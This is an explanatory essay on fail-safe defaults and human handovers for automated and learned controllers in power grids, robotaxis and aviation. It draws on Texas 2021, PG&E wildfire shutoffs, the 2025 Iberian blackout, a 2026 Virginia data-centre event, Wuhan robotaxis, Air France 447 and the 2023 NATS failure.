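| Option | Expected deaths | MWh not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.00 | 300 |
| Y | 0.08 | 200 |
| Z | 0.16 | 100 |

Y beats X, because they tie on deaths and Y delivers more energy. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because their death figures differ by 0.16, which is too much to ignore, so each option loses to another. The controller could instead keep every option within 0.1 of the lowest death figure and pick the one that delivers the most energy, which gives Y. But if X became unavailable, the same rule would pick Z, even though Y was still available and unchanged.

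A weighted sum avoids these loops by putting everything on one scale:

penalty = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

where each q is a quantity such as expected deaths or lost energy, and each w is the weight that someone has given it. Analysts already do this for real power grids. Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*, priced the outages that come with wildfire prevention in California. They used separate values for homes, businesses, industry and customers who power medical devices. Once the weights are in place, a weighted sum produces a definite answer even if one of its inputs is a bad guess, and the answer looks no different.

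### A conflict over 40 ventilators

Suppose that during the ice storm the invented grid has a 5% chance of collapsing within the hour. A collapse would cut off all 1,000 MW for a day. The controller can remove that risk by disconnecting two districts, which together draw 100 MW, for one hour. Of the 400 people in the region who depend on ventilators at home, 40 live in those two districts. Ice has jammed the switches for every other district.

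The rules "never cut power to life support" and "never risk a collapse" conflict here, though each sounds right. The first forbids disconnecting the districts and the second forbids leaving them connected, so if both are hard constraints, the controller has no permitted action.

Each rule is also unclear by itself. Every grid has some risk of collapse, so "never risk a collapse" needs a numerical limit. "Never cut power to life support" might cover only the cuts that the controller makes, or also the cuts that follow from a collapse it could have prevented. Inaction baselines raise the same question of whether to count harm that the controller could have prevented.

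Ranking life first does not settle the choice, because both options endanger life. Many home ventilators have a battery, but some batteries may be flat. Suppose a one-hour power cut would kill one ventilator user in 500 and a day-long blackout would kill one in 20.

| | Disconnect two districts | Keep everyone connected |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among ventilator users | 40 × 0.002 = 0.08 | 0.05 × 400 × 0.05 = 1 |
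| Chance of at least one death | 1 − 0.998⁴⁰ ≈ 7.7% | about 5% |
| Expected MWh not delivered | 100 | 0.05 × 24,000 = 1,200 |

If everyone stays connected, the chance of at least one death is about 5%, because a collapse would almost certainly kill somebody. A controller that puts life first by minimising expected deaths disconnects the districts, while one that puts life first by minimising the chance of anyone dying keeps them connected.

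Disconnecting the districts is better on both expected deaths and lost energy, so a weighted sum of the two favours it whatever the weights. But this result depends on the controller's estimate of a 5% chance of collapse. If the true chance were below 0.4%, disconnecting them would be worse on both measures. The controller has never trained on an ice storm, so its estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

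Duration also matters. If the two districts had to stay disconnected for a whole day, the expected losses would be 2 deaths and 2,400 MWh, twice the expected losses from keeping everyone connected.

A fixed safe state would give an answer here, but only because somebody had chosen it without knowing whom it would affect.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas faced a much larger version of this choice in February 2021. Human operators and conventional relays cut power, so the event is evidence about load shedding as a default, not about learned controllers. The main account is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), an inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

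Shortly after midnight on 15 February, power plants were failing in the cold faster than ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, could make up for them. ERCOT ordered power cuts of 1,000 MW at 1:20 a.m. and another 1,000 MW at 1:45, but more plants failed, and at 1:51 the grid's frequency, normally 60 Hz, dropped below 59.4 Hz. This started a nine-minute timer on protective relays at power plants. If the timer had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, possibly blacking out the entire ERCOT grid. Larger cuts brought the frequency back above 59.4 Hz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. By 2 a.m. the cuts totalled 10,500 MW.

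The frequency had fallen as low as 59.304 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz at which automatic load shedding would have started. The timer for a mass disconnection of power plants had a higher threshold, so it was already counting down, but the load shedding that could have prevented the disconnection had not triggered. The grid depended on operators giving the right orders within minutes. Each threshold may have been reasonable by itself, so checking a trigger has to include comparing it with the triggers of other equipment.

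FERC and NERC concluded that the operators were right to cut off customers. The cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening and continued for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, though fallen lines caused some of these outages.

Operators planned to rotate the cuts so that no one went without power for long. But they had to keep hospitals, police stations and other critical customers connected, and reserve at least 25% of demand for automatic load shedding. The cuts were so large that utilities struggled to find enough other circuits to rotate. Protecting some customers therefore made it harder to keep outages short for the rest. Vulnerable customers weren't always protected either. When the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

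FERC and NERC found that the lists of critical customers also left out most of the natural gas facilities they surveyed. Many Texas power plants burn gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply it need electricity. Some of the power cuts made to save the grid therefore reduced the fuel supply of plants that were still running.

This feedback was probably not the main cause of the crisis. Freezing weather accounted for 58% of the fall in gas production, and loss of power for between a fifth and a quarter. Storm damage and load shedding cut power to gas facilities at the same time, and the inquiry could not separate their effects. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems, 60% had failed or cut output before ERCOT shed any load.

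Texas passed a law in June 2021 that told regulators to map the electricity supply chain and write rules for adding gas facilities to the critical list. Only facilities that have prepared to run in severe weather can qualify. This condition is sensible because protecting a facility that will freeze anyway only shifts power cuts to other customers.

The state eventually counted 246 deaths from the storm. According to The Texas Tribune (2022), it classified 148 as direct, 92 as indirect and 6 as possible. The true number may be much higher. When the official count was 151, BuzzFeed estimated a toll four or five times that number.

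Hypothermia killed 158 people, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas DSHS reports higher death toll from February winter storm*. Another 25 died when an existing illness got worse, including people who lost dialysis, oxygen or power for medical equipment. New Hampshire Public Radio (2022) reported that at least 19 died of carbon monoxide poisoning while trying to warm their homes or cars. Some deaths happened on the roads. The state's count doesn't separate the effects of load shedding from those of the cold.

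Even so, the causes of death help show what a default should protect. In the ventilator example, only people on medical equipment were at risk, but in Texas, hypothermia killed more than six times as many people as worsened illness did. A default that protected every ventilator but ignored indoor temperature would have missed most of the danger.

### Shutoffs and fast-trip settings in California

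In California, preventing fires can mean causing outages. Power lines have started some of the state's most destructive wildfires, and $30 billion in liabilities drove the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) into bankruptcy in 2019. PG&E now uses two defaults that cut power to prevent fires. In a preventive shutoff, it turns off lines when extreme fire weather is forecast. With fast-trip settings, it leaves the lines on but makes their protective devices more sensitive on risky days, so that they cut the current within a tenth of a second when a branch or other object causes a fault.

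The evidence that fast-trip settings prevent fires is good. Warner and colleagues compared ignitions on high-risk days before and after PG&E introduced the settings, on lines with similar underlying risk. They used a learned model to estimate that risk, but did not study a learned controller. On a high-risk day, the settings made a circuit 82% less likely to start a fire through contact with vegetation (95% confidence interval 67% to 90%). Clearing extra vegetation around the lines reduced such ignitions by 48%, with a much wider interval of 3% to 73%.

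PG&E's own figures also show fewer ignitions. Its *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026) counts 57 reportable ignitions in high-risk districts in 2025, the fewest since PG&E's records began in 2015 and about 58% below the average for the three years before the settings were fully in place. The 58% drop covers ignitions from all causes on all days, so it isn't directly comparable with the 82%. It also includes the effects of weather and other safety work. PG&E also calculates ignition rates adjusted for weather. According to Filsinger Energy Partners, the independent monitor of PG&E's safety, those rates fell steadily from 2017 to 2022 and then stayed low, so part of the decline came before PG&E first tried the settings in 2021.

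The drawback is more frequent and longer outages. The average PG&E customer lost power for 96 minutes in 2015 and 276 minutes in 2024. Filsinger Energy Partners attributed the increase to fast-trip settings, preventive shutoffs and a shift of spending away from reliability, but did not estimate how much each contributed. The average fell to 223.7 minutes in 2025. These figures exclude the days with the most severe disruption, so they understate how long some customers were without power.

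A preventive shutoff can also turn out to have been unnecessary. After a shutoff, crews look for damage that could have started a fire if the lines had been live. Filsinger Energy Partners (2025) listed five PG&E shutoffs between November 2024 and January 2025. In the largest, which cut off 21,357 customers, crews found 9 cases of damage and 2 other hazards. In the other four, which each cut off fewer than 600 customers, they found none. Those four resemble spurious trips, although PG&E could not have known beforehand which shutoffs would matter.

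Exit conditions can be difficult too. PG&E (2025) reports that some customers had back-to-back shutoffs over about 47 hours during two overlapping spells of dangerous wind in June 2025.

For someone who depends on medical equipment, the two defaults differ in how much warning they give. A forecast triggers a preventive shutoff, so PG&E can warn people. Before a possible shutoff on 17 May 2026, PG&E (2026) identified the weather four days ahead and began notifying customers two days ahead, which gives a person with a ventilator time to charge batteries or go somewhere else. Fast-trip settings respond to a fault that has already happened, so they give no warning. The resulting outages averaged 137 minutes in 2025. A short outage without warning may be more dangerous to that person than a longer one with two days' notice, a difference that counting minutes of lost power would miss.

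PG&E gave customers at risk of these outages more than 2,100 portable batteries and 1,600 permanent ones in 2025. A battery protects its user whatever the cause of the outage, and the controller doesn't have to identify the user.

The safety effects of the outages themselves are less certain. Energy Safety (2024), the state office that reviews utilities' wildfire plans, told PG&E to make progress on evaluating the safety effects of fast-trip settings. Warner and colleagues measured the benefit in buildings saved and left deaths out of their analysis. Their outage prices therefore help compare the costs of different methods but don't show whether the settings save more lives than they endanger.

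### Whether "protect life" can be a specification

The case for narrow defaults is strong. Fast-trip settings have a measurable trigger, a single action and a limited purpose, and researchers could test whether they worked. The National Academies recommend a similar approach for machines with learned components. Engineers define the range of conditions in which the machine may operate and break that range into a catalogue of scenarios. Ideally, several teams write the requirements independently, since agreement between their versions is a good sign that the requirements are valid.

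Ideally, the machine should not operate outside its defined range, but this requires detecting when it has left that range. The National Academies point out that detectors for this depend on the training data having varied in all the ways that unexpected future conditions will, which nobody can check before deployment.

Some triggers work without recognizing the cause of an emergency. Grid frequency falls in any power shortage, whether the cause is an ice storm, a cyberattack or a failed generator. A default that sheds load when frequency falls can therefore act in situations that nobody foresaw, as a train's air brake can. Such defaults protect equipment and system stability, and they protect people to the extent that people need the system to stay up.

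A general rule to protect life has no such trigger. To apply it to the 40 ventilators, a controller would need to know the chance of a collapse, how long the resulting blackout would last, how many people are on ventilators in each district and the condition of their batteries. It might have records of the ventilators, but it would have to predict most of the rest, and a learned controller would do so with models trained on milder conditions. The rule was supposed to protect people when the controller's judgement was unreliable, but following it requires the same judgement.

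The same difficulty arises in perception. As the National Academies note, nobody knows how to specify formally that an image contains a car. Specifying that it shows a person in danger would be harder still.

Engineers can avoid part of this problem by making the judgement in advance. Before winter, people can decide which customers to protect, how long any district may go without power and how much risk of collapse to accept, so the controller only has to look up the answer. Texas did something close to this, but its lists left out most of the gas facilities that needed protection. Still, anyone who read them before the storm could have noticed the gap, and the state could correct it afterwards by changing the rules. An engineer can't inspect a learned estimate of harm in the same way.

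Lists go out of date, and they can't cover every combination of failures. They also don't remove the value judgement, since someone still has to decide whether 40 people should face a small risk for the sake of 400. But a written list lets a regulator, or the 40 people themselves, see that decision and object to it. Written priorities combined with physical triggers are probably as close as a grid can come to a default that protects life, though they would work best for dangers that someone had thought of.

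### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. High-risk systems must have human oversight, including, where appropriate, a means of stopping the system so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be robust, and the Act mentions "backup or fail-safe plans" as one possible way to achieve this.

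The Act does not define a safe state for a power grid or rank human life against system stability. Its wording fits a machine that can stop, but halting a grid controller leaves the grid running without it, so a company would still have to specify what happens next.

These duties are not yet in force. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one reason for the delay was to give companies access to the necessary technical standards first. The Act lists controllers for electricity supply among its high-risk uses, so the December 2027 date should generally apply to them.

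In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people in charge of oversight and to plan for the AI's failure. Utilities are not legally required to follow the principles.

Technical standards are at an early stage. In 2024, ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It describes methods and risks but doesn't set requirements, and the two bodies have been working on a fuller specification, TS 22440. The older IEC 61508 discourages using AI to correct faults in software that must meet safety integrity level 2 or higher. Engineers who follow it have good reason to keep learned components out of the fallback controller.

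The most specific requirements come from grid rules that were not written for AI. A NERC reliability standard requires operators to minimise the overlap between the circuits they cut by hand and those they reserve for automatic load shedding. The Texas law covers which gas facilities can count as critical. A utility that let a learned controller shed load would still have to follow these rules, which address questions of priority that the AI rules do not.

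## When many systems take their safe default at once

Designers usually judge a fail-safe default by its effect on the device that uses it. A solar plant disconnects when the grid's voltage gets too high for its equipment, and a data centre switches to its own generators when the supply becomes unsteady. Either response is sensible for one site, but when many sites disconnect within a minute, they change the voltage for everyone else, which can make more sites disconnect.

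Many systems took their safe default at once in Spain and Portugal in 2025 and, on a smaller scale, in Virginia in 2026. Both cases involved conventional protection, so they are evidence about defaults, not learned controllers. In Wuhan in 2026, about a hundred driverless taxis stopped at the same time. Those cars use learned components, but the most likely cause was a lost connection.

### How a cascade grows or dies out

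The process is a loop:

1. A device reaches its limit and disconnects to protect itself.
2. Its departure worsens the condition that made it disconnect, such as a high voltage.
3. Devices with slightly higher limits now reach them and disconnect too, which returns the loop to step 2.

The outcome depends on the size of each wave of disconnections compared with the one before. In a simple model, that ratio is

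g = k × m

where k is the rise in voltage, in kilovolts (kV), for each megawatt that disconnects, and m is the number of megawatts that reach their limit for each further kilovolt.

Suppose 100 MW of generators disconnect and the voltage rises by 1 kV, so k is 0.01. If another 50 MW reach their limit with each kilovolt, g is 0.5. The waves are 100, 50, 25 MW and so on, shrinking as long as g stays below 1, and the total approaches 100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200 MW. If 120 MW reach their limit with each kilovolt, g is 1.2. The waves are then 100, 120, 144 and 173 MW, and as long as g stays above 1 they keep growing until no generators are left or something else lowers the voltage.

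On a real grid, g changes as the voltage rises. If most generators have limits close to 440 kV, very few will disconnect at 430 kV, and for years every small disturbance may die out. Operators could reasonably conclude that the grid is stable, until a larger disturbance pushes the voltage close to 440 kV and many generators disconnect.

Unlike a common-cause failure inside one plant, a cascade doesn't require any safeguard to break. Every device can work exactly as its designers intended.

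### Data centres in Virginia

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a wire on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia pulled loose from its fitting. The line's protection cut off the fault within about 50 milliseconds, then tried several times to switch the line back on, as designed. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, nearby data centres unexpectedly switched to backup power.

The first wave took 2,970 MW of demand off the grid. The voltage rose because less power was flowing through the lines, and a second wave of 1,099 MW disconnected in response. PJM put the total at about 3,800 MW, the largest such loss it had experienced.

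The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, which is more than the reported total. The timing is also unclear. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows demand across PJM's grid already down by 3,779 MW at 7:56:45, but the local utility, Dominion Energy, dates the second wave to 7:57:40. Some data centres may have returned to the grid between the waves, or the two companies may have measured different things. Dominion calls its findings preliminary.

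Taken at face value, the second wave was 37% as large as the first. At that ratio, the losses would have levelled off at about 4,700 MW even if nothing had lowered the voltage. The true ratio may be smaller, because the line's last attempts to switch back on came 10 to 15 seconds before the second wave, and the resulting voltage dips may have contributed to it.

The voltage came down after protective equipment disconnected capacitor banks, which raise voltage, and operators took further steps. Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the balance of supply and demand back within its permitted range in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30. The data centres reconnected within half an hour. The event did no serious damage to the grid's reliability, but it was about two and a half times as large as those of 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025, which each involved about 1,500 MW.

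The 2024 event shows that devices can disconnect together without a loop. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* attributes six faults in 82 seconds to a failed lightning arrester, a device that protects a line from surges. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the line's protection cleared them all properly.

Many of the data centres counted voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switched to backup power until somebody reconnected them by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid, and it did not return for hours. Because the sites were counting the same dips and used similar rules, they could switch together without affecting one another.

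The precaution has little downside for a single data centre. Its computers and cooling equipment are sensitive to voltage, and its batteries can supply them only until a generator starts. But many sites took the precaution at once, and PJM's operators had to deal with the resulting surplus power. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the sites were too sensitive and appeared to be disconnecting too early.

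### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025 also began with high voltage, but this time generators disconnected. A panel of 49 experts set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026.

Many of the generators were absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage, so when one of these generators disconnected, the voltage rose for the generators that remained.

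From 12:32 p.m., voltages rose across much of the Spanish grid. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules had them absorb reactive power in proportion to their output, so they absorbed less of it just when the grid needed them to absorb more. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists three large disconnections that followed:

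| Time | Place | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Several provinces | 928 MW |

These come to 2,010 MW. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* includes smaller losses and gives a total of more than 2,500 MW in about 78 seconds. Each of the three large losses was bigger than the one before, as in a loop with g above 1, though other changes on the grid were also pushing the voltage up. By 12:33:19 the two countries' grids were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and within seconds both collapsed. More than 50 million people lost power, and parts of Spain were without it for as long as 16 hours.

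Some generators disconnected too soon. The panel found overvoltage protection set below the limits the rules required, and some plants disconnected instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV on occasion, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Much of Europe uses an upper operating limit of 420 kV. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them. According to pv magazine, the panel could not establish why some of the disconnections happened because of gaps in the data.

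Both countries had automatic defence plans, which worked as designed. Their designers planned mainly for a generation shortage that lowers the frequency, as in Texas in 2021. A frequency trigger does not respond to dangerous voltage while the frequency is normal, and in Spain the frequency fell only after high voltage had caused many generators to disconnect. Load shedding could not remove the high voltage, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage further, as it did in Virginia.

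Protection settings were only part of the cause. In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two periods of oscillation in power and voltage. Operators damped them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. Several conventional power stations controlled voltage less effectively than the rules required. Spain also had reactors, equipment that absorbs reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. About 58% of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

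*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, adds that renewable plants could have helped control the voltage if the rules had required it. The Spanish operator had already spotted this gap and was waiting for regulators to approve a change. The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. They also showed that much more inertia (the resistance to sudden changes that heavy spinning generators provide) would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe, and UKERC rejects the popular explanation that the grid had too little of it.

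An earlier incident, in July 2021, had given some warning. The Iberian peninsula separated from the European grid for about an hour, and some customers lost power, but the grid suffered no major damage. In its *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators, concluded that keeping small, locally connected generators from disconnecting was essential to security.

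### Robotaxis in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer as saying that at least 100 cars were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. There were some collisions, though police said nobody was hurt.

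The cause is still uncertain. An automated message in one of the cars cited a "network issue", according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication breakdown more likely. A commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a programmed stop meant to minimise risk. This is plausible, but it isn't an official finding. After the service had partly returned to Wuhan, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed.

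If the commentary is right, the cars stopped on ordinary roads because they shared a connection and a default, so the incident is weak evidence of how learned perception handles unfamiliar input. Waymo's cars had blocked streets in San Francisco three months earlier, when a power cut put out the traffic lights.

One stopped car is tolerable because traffic can usually get round it and staff can soon reach it, but neither is true when a hundred cars stop on a city's main roads. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that the stop may have been designed without considering how a large-scale failure would affect traffic. Tests of single cars would be unlikely to reveal this problem, however many miles they covered.

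Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, reported that China had responded by suspending new autonomous driving permits across the industry nationwide. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, reported that it was granting them again by late July. A draft national standard completed in June would require a car to control itself safely with its own equipment when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails.

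### Ride-through rules

The most direct way to stop a cascade is to forbid devices from disconnecting too early. A ride-through rule sets how far the voltage may move, and for how long, before a device may disconnect. Grid operators have applied such rules to wind and solar plants, whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019.

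Data centres are now getting similar attention. In July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit the first enforceable reliability standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. PJM doesn't expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. In Europe, the ENTSO-E panel recommended that operators check generators' protection settings and that small solar systems be able to ride through high voltage.

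A ride-through rule requires each device to stay connected through conditions that its protection was designed to avoid. A dip of 50 milliseconds is a small burden because a data centre's batteries can bridge it. Repeated dips drain batteries that can supply the site only briefly, which may be why owners adopted counting rules. High voltage is a greater concern because it can damage equipment that stays connected. A sensible rule therefore sets an upper voltage limit, above which a device may disconnect at once. But if every device has the same limit, they may all disconnect together when the voltage exceeds it.

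### Staggered thresholds

Operators can reduce that danger by spreading the limits out. Suppose the region in the earlier example has 1,200 MW of generators whose limits are spread evenly over 10 kV. That is 120 MW per kilovolt, and the loop runs away. Spreading the same limits over 24 kV lowers this to 50 MW per kilovolt, and the loop dies out.

Different time delays work similarly. If some devices disconnect after one second and others after ten, equipment that lowers the voltage has time to act before the second group disconnects. Reconnection needs staggering too. NERC warned that operators could also have difficulty balancing a large block of demand that returns at once.

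Staggering the limits affects owners unequally. Devices with the lowest limits have more spurious trips, while those with the highest limits stay connected through the worst voltages. The owner of a solar plant might fairly object to losing income so that a neighbour can keep running. Staggering also needs a gap between the highest voltage in normal operation and the highest that equipment can survive. In Spain, the voltage in normal operation could reach 435 kV, and some generators were allowed to disconnect at that same voltage, so there was hardly any range over which to spread the limits.

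It may be better to reduce the effect of each departure, which lowers k. The panel recommended that generators adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, rather than in proportion to their output, and that operators automate the switching of reactors. A generator that actively lowers the voltage makes its neighbours less likely to disconnect. This adds wear to the owner's equipment and sometimes reduces its output, because equipment that handles more reactive power may have less capacity for the power the owner sells.

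### Coordinated defaults

A third approach is to plan the defaults together. An operator could limit how many data centres may switch to backup power at once, or a taxi company could program its cars to leave the main road and spread out over side streets before stopping. For the invented grid, the specification of a default would need one more line that sets the maximum number of districts that may disconnect at once.

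Coordination can leave a device waiting for permission while its equipment overheats. It also tends to rely on communication, and a lost connection probably stopped the cars in Wuhan. Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) points to centralised cloud systems as the reason robotaxi fleets are so vulnerable to mass shutdowns. A coordinated default therefore needs a local backup for when the connection fails.

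That local default has to be acceptable when the whole fleet uses it, since a failed connection may affect every car. "Drive slowly to the nearest place off the road" might be acceptable on a quiet evening, but not when a hundred cars are heading for the same few lay-bys. Each car may also have a fault that makes moving dangerous, as the Cruise car did when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath.

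### Fleets that run one learned model

None of these events shows learned controllers failing together because they had learned the same thing, but there are good reasons to expect such failures. Copies of one model, with the same settings and no randomness, give the same output for the same input. An ice storm gives similar inputs to every controller in a region, so if one copy misclassifies the storm as a sensor fault, other copies nearby probably will too. Mechanical relays respond slightly differently from one another because of wear and variations in manufacture, but copies of a neural network don't wear, and a company can update all of them overnight.

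Suppose 1,000 devices run copies of a controller, each with a monitor that wrongly triggers the default 1% of the time. If the false alarms are independent, about 10 devices are in their default state at any moment, and the number rarely goes above 20. If the alarms all have the same cause, the number is zero for 99% of the time and 1,000 for the other 1%. The average is 10 in both cases, and a test of any single device would give the same false-alarm rate, so only a test of the whole fleet would reveal the difference.

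Real fleets fall in between, because devices in different places get different readings. The danger is greatest when unusual conditions are widespread, because monitors are most likely to trigger then. Zhang's monitor for distribution networks, for example, handed over control in most of its tests, which concentrated on such conditions. If every network in a region ran a copy, one heatwave could make most of them switch to their fallback on the same afternoon. The harm would depend on what that fallback was.

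A controller trained in a simulator where it is the only device of its kind learns what happens when one device disconnects. When a thousand copies are in service, their combined actions create conditions that were not in the training distribution. A recoverable set calculated for a single device can also be wrong, because the plant's next state now depends on what the other copies do.

Engineers can simulate the whole fleet together, introduce random delays, or install an update on a few devices at a time. They can also use different models, trained on different data, so that fewer devices make the same mistake at once. Some devices may then be somewhat less safe individually, because they won't run the best available model. The company also has to test and maintain several models instead of one.

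## Handing the decision to people

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person. Google's operators can override the cooling system, Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent defers to a mentor, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight. Handing the decision to a person is itself a fail-safe default, and it works only under certain conditions.

### What a handover needs

Suppose the monitor on the example grid raises an alarm during the ice storm and passes control to an operator. The operator must be free from other alarms and have enough time to act. They also need an accurate picture of the grid, recent practice at running it by hand, and the authority to cut power to thousands of homes without first asking a manager.

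The time condition is a sum:

wait + notice + understand + act ≤ time available

In the overloaded-line example, the fallback controller had to start within 2 minutes. If an operator takes 15 seconds to notice the alarm, 75 to understand it and 20 to give the order, 110 of the 120 seconds are gone. The handover would fail if the alarm had to wait more than 10 seconds for the operator's attention.

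Handovers can succeed under pressure. In Texas in 2021, operators stopped the fall in frequency with less than five minutes left on the timer, but they had been ordering power cuts for half an hour and already understood the problem. An operator called in by a learned controller without warning starts with much less information.

A person who misunderstands the situation can make things worse. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport safety board, describes a driverless Waymo car, which uses learned components, in Austin, Texas. The car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out.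 There was no crash, and investigators have not yet determined the cause.

Letting a car reject human advice involves a trade-off. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote assistants only give advice, which the car can reject. This should protect passengers from bad advice, though it did not help in Austin. But a car that rejects good advice could stay stuck, a possibility that the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, thought deserved more attention.

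### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the others to the operator, who therefore gets the hardest cases. The operator also gets less practice, because the routine work that used to teach people how the plant behaves is now automatic. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

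Watching the controller does not replace practice. Bainbridge cited research showing that people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a pump slowly weakens and the controller keeps opening a valve to make up for it, the flow looks normal until the valve is fully open, and the operator then takes over a plant with no margin left.

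Operators can practise in a simulator, but as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge was writing about conventional automation, and the problem is probably worse with a learned controller, because the operator can't look up the rule it was following.

Most measurements of how quickly people take over come from driving simulators. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car when nothing urgent was happening, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were using a handheld device. Regaining good control takes longer. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

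These drivers were returning to a task they knew well. A grid operator who has to work out which lines have fallen would probably need minutes, and may never have run a network in that condition.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, as designed, and left the two co-pilots to fly by hand at night. The automation was conventional rather than learned, so the accident is evidence only about handing control to people by default.

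The aircraft was still flying level, and valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed by almost 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The co-pilots were available and had full authority over the aircraft. They also had some time, since keeping the nose and engine power steady would have been a safe first response. But they lacked practice and an accurate understanding of the situation. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its 2012 report that neither had trained at high altitude in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

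The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated the reading as invalid, and it could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall. The autopilot had handed over control because its measurements were unreliable, and the pilots had to use some of the same measurements.

### The British air traffic failure of 2023

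At 8:32 a.m. on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, a computer system at NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control, received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The system ran programmed software with no learned components, and the plan was valid. CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the British aviation regulator, explains what happened next:

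1. The software looked for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added them.
2. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
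3. According to the software's calculation, the aircraft would therefore leave British airspace before entering it. The system shut down its own processing to keep corrupt data from reaching air traffic controllers.
4. The backup system took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and shut down too.

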